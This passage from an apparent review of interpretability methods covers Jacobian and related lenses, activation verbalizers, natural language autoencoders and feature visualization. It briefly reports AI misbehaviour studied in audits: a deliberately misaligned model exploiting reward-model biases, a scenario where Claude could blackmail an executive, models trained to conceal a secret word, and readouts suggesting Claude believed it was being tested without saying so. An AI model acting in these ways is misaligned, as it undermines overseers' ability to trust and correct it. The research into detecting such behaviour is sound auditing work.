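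They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix hardly differs from the identity. The lens's advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from the vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. If this holds for Pythia too, the frequent words that Gupta and colleagues found in that model's first layers would reflect the lens more than the model.

### A failure on GPT-2 and successes on larger models

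In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, with a near tie at the remaining layer. The tester is a self-described beginner, but a programming error is an unlikely explanation because setting J_ℓ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes.

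This test measured how high each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 predicted next, over 60 prompts. The result agrees with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who had found their lens worse than the logit lens on the same kind of measure.

The tester's second measure is harder to dismiss because it covered the words one to five positions ahead, where a lens built from effects on later positions might be expected to do well. At layer 9 of the small model, the logit lens scored 8 to 9 nats better at every distance, so it typically gave those words a probability thousands of times higher. Still, influencing later words is different from predicting them. For example, while a model works out the colour of Mars, "Mars" belongs in the readout even if the word never appears in the text.

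Details of the fitting made a large difference, though not enough to change the outcome. The first few positions of a text often have unusually large activations, and leaving out the first 32 improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in GPT-2's early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the matrix entries, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them fillers. A lens can thus score well by guessing common words, without reading anything specific from the activation.

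Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show that agreement with the output is a poor measure of whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts. They gave Qwen3.6-27B the text "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". At 39 layers before the target, the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction only 2 percent of the time, yet the lens recovered "Italy", which the text never mentions.

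Testing GPT-2 for intermediate concepts would require prompts that it can solve through an unspoken step, and models this small can solve few of them. The nearest evidence comes from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, more than twice the size of GPT-2 medium. *The Jacobian lens*, an online chapter about the method, reports that the Jacobian lens recovers this model's intermediate concepts better than the logit lens does, mainly in the middle layers. Neither lens finds much on the hardest tasks. On rhymes, the Jacobian lens scores 0.039 out of 1 and the logit lens scores 0.031; on associations, they score 0.053 and 0.003.

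Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen3.6-27B using a lens made from only 25 texts. They also found that when an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," was followed by a line break, the readout contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Steering against the Chinese tokens made the model worse at recognizing what kind of text it was reading. These results are preliminary, and the tokens might indicate confusion rather than an attempt to resolve it.

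The replications don't contradict the failure on GPT-2, because they tested for something different. The logit lens is better for predicting what a small model will output next. The Jacobian lens is better for showing intermediate steps that a model doesn't write out, though the evidence for this comes mainly from models large enough to take such steps.

### Whether the early layers have anything to read

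In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails to read these layers or the layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

One of their experiments suggests that something changes in the model at about this depth. They replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. As they varied the proportions, the activations in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38 out of 100, the activations stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. The experiment doesn't use the lens, so the jump can't be an artefact of the lens. But a layer whose activations still lie between two countries could hold words for both.

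Blank, Bhatia and Nanda believe that the lens is at fault. In *R-Lens* (2026), they suggest that errors accumulate as the derivatives pass back through many layers, and they change the way the derivatives are calculated:

- They treat the factor by which each normalization divides as a constant.
- They do the same with the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function.
- Where the MLP multiplies two signals a and b, they split the credit evenly. Ordinary derivatives, multiplied by their inputs, would give each signal the full product ab and so count it twice.

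The model itself runs as before. With these changes, "basketball" appeared on the word "Jordan" at layer 4 rather than layer 20, and "Japan" appeared on "sushi" at layer 2 rather than layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed it at that position. The R-lens did not improve results on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

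Some of these early readings may involve very little computation. "Sushi" and "Japan" occur together so often that the vector for "sushi" could point partly towards "Japan" before the model has begun to process the question. The changed calculation also doesn't give the network's true derivative, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that R-lens directions affect the output.

An ablation test supports them better than the examples do. On 30 two-step questions, Blank and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction, except in two smaller models when they ablated only the first half of the layers. Early layers therefore seem to contain some readable concepts that the model uses, but the test doesn't show that they contain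 as many as the middle layers.

### When averaging gives the same matrix as regression

Yan and colleagues also blame the lens for the early noise, and they give a mathematical reason. Let f(h) be the average of the final activations at the same and later positions, as a function of an earlier activation h. One could approximate f by ordinary linear regression, choosing the matrix W and the vector b that minimize the average of

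‖f(h) − (W h + b)‖²

The best matrix is W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹. A result by the statistician Charles Stein implies that if h has a Gaussian distribution (and f is reasonably smooth), then

average Jacobian of f = W*

In other words, averaging the derivatives gives exactly the same matrix as fitting a straight line to the data.

The average derivative of a function can differ from its regression slope when the input isn't Gaussian. For example, the derivative of f(h) = h³ is 3h². If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of h² is 1 and the average of h⁴ is 3, so the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

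The lens therefore approximates f with two kinds of error. A linear map can't exactly match a curved function, and the average derivative differs from the slope of the best linear fit when activations aren't Gaussian. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink in Qwen3-8B's later layers, which would explain why the lens fails in early ones.

The theorem also complicates the usual explanation of why the Jacobian lens is better than trained ones. Gurnee and colleagues call their method causal and the tuned lens correlational. If activations were exactly Gaussian, a regression on f would produce the same matrix as their averaging, and this contrast would disappear. The difference in practice must come from activations not being Gaussian, or from the tuned lens being trained to match next-token probabilities and including a constant vector.

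W*, which Yan and colleagues call the optimal linear readout, is optimal for predicting later activations. The tuned lens predicts best but recovers the fewest intermediate steps, so a Jacobian lens closer to W* would not necessarily be more useful for inspecting a computation.

### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the readout contained "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. Concepts that span several tokens need their own vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways to get them.

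Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would naturally appear. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w, and compute

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. By Stein's result, these vectors would approximate J-lens vectors if activations were Gaussian. The template lens shows "blackmail" as one word, and its success rate on two-step questions stays about the same for concepts of one to four tokens, while that of the Jacobian lens falls sharply. But it sometimes reads ahead like the tuned lens, and a few words appear in many readouts for no apparent reason. Gurnee and colleagues simply remove them from the list.

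The oracle lens uses two trained auxiliary models instead of a list. One turns any phrase into a template vector, and the other proposes phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. On a prompt about a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the lens produced "this dosage be toxic and" before Claude had begun to answer. On average, its phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance in activations, after rescaling to equalize the variance in all directions. Training the two extra models takes much more compute than the other lenses need.

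Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tried to avoid most of this preparation. Their Concept Lens works in two stages, which they illustrate with a sentence that describes a black hole and asks for the name of its boundary:

1. An existing lens supplies likely first tokens, here "black". The model then sees the original text together with that token and completes it to candidates such as "black hole".
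2. Each candidate goes into a fixed text that ends with "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on this neutral sentence, minus their usual average, become the candidate's vector. The method ranks candidates by how closely their vectors match the original activation after both have passed through the lens.

The first stage can add content that was not in the activation. The model has the whole text as input, and when Gong and colleagues gave it the correct first token, it completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. Only the second stage tests candidates against the activation. Its ranking seems to depend on the activation, because replacing the activation with one from a paired text, while keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed, shifted the ranking towards the paired text's concept.

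Across 2,400 prompts on each of five open models, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten at one or more middle layers in 36.6 percent of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens. The template lens did so in 21.7 percent, but its word list contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts. When Gong and colleagues added the right answer to every candidate list, the template lens reached 67.5 to 80.8 percent, depending on the model, and Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens reached 80.2 to 98.8 percent. Much of Concept Lens's lead in the full test therefore came from including the right concept among its candidates.

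A readout counts as successful here if it includes the concept that the prompt's author had in mind. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may answer without representing that concept, in which case a readout without it would be correct.

### Networks that repeat their layers

Some newer transformers run the same layers several times before producing an output. Wang and Reid tested the lens on two of them, treating every repetition as a separate layer. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, while Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, which ran 16 times in this experiment.

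When Wang and Reid aimed a separate lens at the end of each of Ouro's passes, they could read concepts from the second pass on. A lens aimed at the model's final output showed little but punctuation during the first three passes, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model does no meaningful work until the fourth.

Wang and Reid followed "Italy" in the question about the boot-shaped country to find where the lens stops detecting it. The concept was present in both the second and the third pass, but the averaged Jacobian didn't carry it from one to the other. It carried other content across better. Ouro's training requires the activation at the end of every pass to predict the next token directly. Wang and Reid conclude that each pass converts its results into a form that can do this, and that the next pass converts them back nonlinearly, which a single average matrix can't reproduce.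 In Huginn, which has no such requirement, the lens works across about two repetitions.

A meaningless readout can therefore come from a lens that fails to map the activation to its target layer. Fitting another lens to a nearer layer can distinguish this failure from an activation with no readable content, if the nearer layer is itself readable.

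## Sentences written by a second model about an activation

A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related, but a sentence can state that the model is working out how many legs a spider has. Researchers get such sentences by inserting the activation into a second language model, the verbalizer, and having it write a description or answer a question. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target, the model under study, and often has extra training for the task. Because it can write good English about almost anything, its output is easy to read, but it is hard to tell whether the content came from the activation.

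### Inserting an activation into a prompt

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the earliest of these methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, which date from 2024 and need no training. The researcher runs the target on a text and takes the activation at the last token. The verbalizer then processes a prompt that asks for, say, the name of a city, and the researcher replaces its activation at one position with the one from the target. It isn't obvious which layer of the verbalizer can use the inserted vector, so tests of Patchscopes generally try every layer and count a success if any output contains the right answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, that allows 32 attempts per question.

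LatentQA trains the verbalizer instead. Its training examples come from conversations that open with an instruction, such as a request to talk about paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives a question about the assistant's behaviour, along with activations from later in the conversation, and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction. Activation oracles are verbalizers that get the same kind of training on a wider mix of about a million examples, including classification tasks and predicting the tokens around an activation.

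Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, give the formula by which an activation h enters an oracle. Where the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token is r, the new activation is

r + s ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

with s normally set to 1. The oracle thus receives the direction of h, rescaled to the length of r, and never learns how long h was.

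Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* demonstrates the method on models trained to play Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle can often name the word from the activations when asked.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training on questions requires known answers, and nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary activation. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proposed a way around this. They train the verbalizer together with a reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. One round of training goes as follows:

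1. Take an activation h from a layer in the middle or later part of the target and scale it to length one.
2. Insert it in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and let the verbalizer write several alternative descriptions, each made up of four or five short passages.
3. Give each description z to the reconstructor. This is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. A learned affine map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
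4. Reward the verbalizer with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that descriptions with a smaller error than their alternatives become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the error on the same descriptions.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose that guessing the mean leaves an average squared error of 0.5, and that the autoencoder reduces it to 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. If both vectors have length one, the squared error equals 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ), so this corresponds to an average cosine of 0.925 between the original and the rebuilt activation.

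Both models need preparation, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each text stops. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the training rounds then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

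The autoencoder starts from guesses that Claude made from text, without seeing any activations. Later training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. A penalty for straying from the initial behaviour keeps the English readable, but it doesn't test whether the content is true.

### Reading an answer or working it out

Like the tuned lens, a verbalizer can name "Paris" when the activation holds only France and a request for a capital. But a linear map can do little more than add up scores, whereas a verbalizer can recall a biography or solve an equation. (Image generators add content in a similar way.)

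The verbalizer may also reconstruct the target's input from the activation and paraphrase it. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion and attribute many apparent successes of oracles to it. This is unsurprising, because oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby tokens. A paraphrase shows that the input can be recovered from the activation, but the researcher already had the input.

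Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers provide anything beyond this. They began with six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, about matters such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. If the questions required information from inside the target, the baseline should have done worse. The average scores were:

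| | Patchscopes | LatentQA training | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's layer 15 activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82 percent on currencies, compared with 79 percent for the LatentQA verbalizer. On athletes' sports it scored 76 percent, compared with the verbalizer's 84, so the text accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the verbalizer's success there.

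These results show that the old questions were a poor test. Li and colleagues built a better one by training the target on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so a person's name gave some indication of their country. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3 percent. Its answers agreed better with the unshuffled facts, which the target had not learned but anyone could guess from the names. In a third version, the facts were invented as well, and both methods scored zero.

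Those zeros are open to another explanation, since the invented facts may not have been present in the activations that the verbalizer received. Li and colleagues then gave the verbalizer the invented facts too, using more people and at most ten possible answers per question. Averaging their results over six kinds of fact gives:

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
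|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

Because there are so few possible answers, some of these successes must be luck, particularly for Patchscopes, which made many attempts. But the target in the second row had never seen the invented answers, so every correct answer there came from the verbalizer, including the lucky guesses. The verbalizer stated the facts about as often whether or not the target had learned them.

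### Evidence that some content comes from the target

Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested factual questions. The Taboo game gives a more favourable result. In Torrielli and colleagues' version, the target receives only a short prompt such as "Hint me", and the oracle receives activations from the end of that prompt. The prompt contains neither the secret word nor a hint about it, and the oracle has not had the training that taught the target the word. Four oracles still named the right word in 17 to 65 percent of samples, compared with 5 percent for random guessing among the 20 secret words.

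*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about the work of Jakkli and colleagues, suggests that the game may be unusually easy because training a model on a single secret can add much the same vector to all its activations. The post also describes a similar success. When the researchers steered a model very weakly towards pirates, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the model's text, and a language model that read the same text did not detect it.

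Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for less artificial cases by asking Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't use when asked for it directly. However, the verbalizer had learned from descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and may have picked up some skill at guessing such things from the topic and style.

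An auditor may not mind whether a fact came from the verbalizer or the target if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents included an invented Oxford study about the biases of reward models, which are models that score answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the study, although the autoencoder's training text did not. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so these mentions could have come from what it had already learned rather than from any activation. In that case, the descriptions would still show an auditor what the target had learned, but not what it was representing at that moment. The activations probably contributed something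 too, because autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

### Picking the right activation among 1,000

A high reconstruction score seems to offer a check on the descriptions, since they are the reconstructor's only input. In *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) tried this check on a similar pair of models that he had developed for Qwen3-8B, independently of Anthropic. He generated descriptions for 1,000 activations and converted each description back into a vector. For 95.7 percent of these vectors, the nearest of the 1,000 original activations was the one described.

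Chalnev then used a language model to answer simple questions from the descriptions, and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations, each taken at the last token of a text:

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
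| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the result for language is no better than chance. Adding multilingual text to the training raised it to 78.5 percent. In a test on sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer and had the right first digit about half the time, while a probe found the first digit every time.

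The two findings are compatible because picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, or the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions. A description can provide that much by getting the topic, the genre and the last few words roughly right, even if it misses the language entirely and gets details wrong. For a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, Chalnev's model wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. That description is still much closer to the right activation than a description of a court case would be.

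*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions from one of Anthropic's released autoencoders. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and Denamganaï checked whether the original activation was closer to that vector than to the vector for a rival description. The right description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 percent of comparisons with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false. The second result is barely distinguishable from chance, given 35 such pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment also treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one, but these descriptions already contain many errors, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

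Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, found even clearer evidence that good reconstruction does not require true statements. They trained an autoencoder from initial guesses that were all implausible. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor can evidently learn what a false statement stands for, as long as the verbalizer uses it consistently.

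If such a code depended on wording, rewording the descriptions should lower the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This makes it unlikely that the models hide information in the choice or order of words. It does not rule out a code that works through meaning, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated.

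### Better scores and more invented details

The reconstruction score covers all the claims in a description at once. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked each claim against the text that the target had read. In four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the text either contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. For a text that gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one autoencoder in the study produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in a single sentence.

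Another language model that saw only these descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but its sound and spelling are roughly right, and a reader can infer from it that a name comes next.

The share of unsupported claims also overstates the problem somewhat. If the target model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" and the description correctly says so, the claim still counts as unsupported because the plan isn't in the text. This doesn't explain the invented names and quotations, though.

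Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and tracked an index that combines unsupported claims with defects in the writing. The index rose with the reconstruction score, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims in their own models. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the studies used different judges and the index also counts bad writing, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more truthful in either study.

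Part of the explanation is mathematical. A description z usually fits many possible activations. If μ(z) is their average, and all activations and estimates have length one, the smallest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2 ‖μ(z)‖

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down. Without a description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward. A statement that narrows the options to right and up gives an average of length 0.71 and reduces the error to 0.59. Because the reward depends on where the average moves, a wrong but related name can get a substantial reward if it moves the estimate closer to the activation than a cautious phrase such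 as "some person" would.

Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the reconstructor with one that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description. In the example, such a reconstructor does reward "it is horizontal". Compared with the standard method, which they also ran themselves, the new reconstructor lowered the share of claims with no support in the text from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma 3 12B, from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus, a third open model. The descriptions stayed about as useful for prediction.

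### Confident errors and blind spots

Activation oracles have a related problem, because they answer just as fluently when they are wrong. Torrielli and colleagues asked their four oracles to rate their confidence in the secret word from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless. One oracle gave 100 to both a correct and an incorrect answer, and its average rating was higher when it was wrong.

Asking the same question twenty times worked much better. The most common answer came up in 75 percent of the samples when it was right and in 10 percent when it was wrong. If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one directly works better still. This more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. In a real audit, though, the auditor often has no such list. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) revised the training itself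 to reduce vague and invented answers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal.

An oracle can also fail to mention something that is plainly there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of Taboo models, expecting each oracle to become a specialist in its own model's secret. The opposite happened. For models that gave hints willingly, and whose training had consisted only of the game, the oracles recovered the exact word at these rates:

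| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

Linear probes could still detect the concept inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the information was present but did not reach the answer. Perhaps the oracle had learned to ignore the concept because it was present in every training example and rarely helped with the questions. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. Even so, training a verbalizer on the model being audited can make the verbalizer worse at finding what that model hides.

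### How the developers read the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders invent details, and they looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, the autoencoder's description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than claims that appeared once.

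On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim, as one would expect if a wrong name can substitute for the right one.

Based on these results, they recommend their own practice of reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to what recurs across tokens, and checking factual claims against the text. They then test any resulting hypothesis with other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and references to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found translated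 prompts paired with replies still in the original language.

All these signs of reliability come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors care about claims of what the model believes or intends, and nobody knows whether the same signs work for those. Repetition in particular could mislead, because neighbouring activations are similar and a verbalizer could make the same wrong inference from each.

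Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely partly on comparing conditions instead of trusting individual descriptions. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether the second model's description of any token's activation suggested that Claude believed it was in a test. This happened in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The rate tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. They treat the rate as a relative measure, so 20 percent does not mean that Claude believed it was in a test a fifth of the time.

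Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce invented details by rewarding claims that a judge could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder had generated a description naming Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the new one generated the phrase "likely university setting". Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail.

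They also found that longer training can make an autoencoder less useful. Its reconstruction score kept improving, but its descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and at naming a plausible method behind the target's answer to a maths problem. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had asked whether released autoencoders can show how a model solves such a problem when the model doesn't write out any steps, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

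## Synthesizing the input that most excites a component

Feature visualization searches for an input that activates a component as strongly as possible, whereas lenses and verbalizers turn an existing activation into words. Researchers mostly apply it to networks that process images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the activation rises, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. The output is a picture, which may show fur for one neuron and curved lines for another.

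The method dates from 2009, and much later work builds on the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe in *Feature Visualization*. If a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron when the network processes the image x, the search goes as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute a(x).
3. Compute the gradient ∇a(x). It contains one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased.
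4. Change x to x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size.
5. Return to step 2. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 rounds for each picture.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. The search also works for larger targets. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the image, and the outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximize a whole channel. For a class such as "golf ball", *Feature Visualization* favors maximizing the class's score rather than its probability, because the search can raise the probability just by making the other classes less likely.

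Finding the photographs that most activate a neuron is simpler than synthesizing an image, but photographs contain many things at once, which can make it unclear what the neuron responds to. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it could easily be mistaken for a clock detector, but the images synthesized to activate it consistently showed curves.

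### Why a plain search ends in noise

Without further restrictions, the search produces an image like television static, full of fine patterns that strongly activate the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these images to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to make mistakes through changes people hardly notice.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by an invisible amount raises the activation by 0.0002. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises it by 30, which could put it far above the activation that any photograph produces.

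The gradient also tends to have a checkerboard pattern, which the search adds to the image. The pattern arises because many layers apply their filters only at every second position. If a filter is three pixels wide, neighbouring placements overlap by one pixel, so every other pixel falls under two placements and the rest fall under one. The gradient tends to be larger where the placements overlap. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert consider such effects important but say they don't fully understand the noise.

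### What the remedies add to the picture

Researchers suppress the noise by making some images easier to reach than others. With the two most common kinds of remedy, the search maximizes

average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ − λR(x)

where R measures how unnatural the image is by some criterion, and λ sets how much this matters.

A popular choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for static and low for smooth images, but it is also high for fine hair and sharp edges. The picture synthesized for a neuron that responds to such details may therefore be smoother than anything that excites the neuron in practice.

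The transformations τ are small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. In every round, the program in *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. A pattern that excites the component only when each pixel is in exactly the right place then loses its effect. This removes much of the noise, but it would also hide a component's real sensitivity to exact positions.

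Another remedy is to have the search adjust the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of its pixels, scaled so that coarse waves change more easily than fine ones. The same images still produce the highest activations, but a search usually stops at one of many local peaks, and the scaling affects which one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images.

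These measures worked well on InceptionV1 but not on later, deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that the pictures for a vision transformer contained much more fine detail than photographs do. Each wave that makes up a picture has a magnitude and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average across real photographs and searches only over the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognize objects. Every picture therefore has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, whatever the neuron responds to.

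Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximization altogether. Their method takes real images, either photographs of a class or the image patches most relevant to an inner neuron, and records the activations they produce in a few layers. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the activations in each channel, sorted by size, match those for the real images. To test the results, they asked the network itself to classify the pictures made for its classes. On the classifier ResNet-50, the shares it assigned to the intended class were:

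| Method | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Fourier components | 21.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% |
| VITAL | 99.9% |

In the first two rows, the search tried to raise the score of the intended class, but some other class usually scored higher. VITAL's result is much better, but its target came from photographs of the class. Its pictures therefore provide less independent evidence about a neuron than their quality suggests. If all the photographs that activate a beak detector also contain grass, matching them could put grass in the picture. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron.

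The most realistic pictures come from learned priors, usually a second network trained to generate images. The search considers only images this second network can produce. If the generator was trained on animals, a neuron that responds to stripes could yield a complete zebra. Both *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues warn that you can't tell which parts of such a picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

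A single picture can also leave out much of what a neuron responds to. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert searched for several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another neuron, the method produced cats, foxes and cars. But rewarding differences can also add unrelated things to a picture, including eyes.

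### A dog detector that looks like a stripe detector

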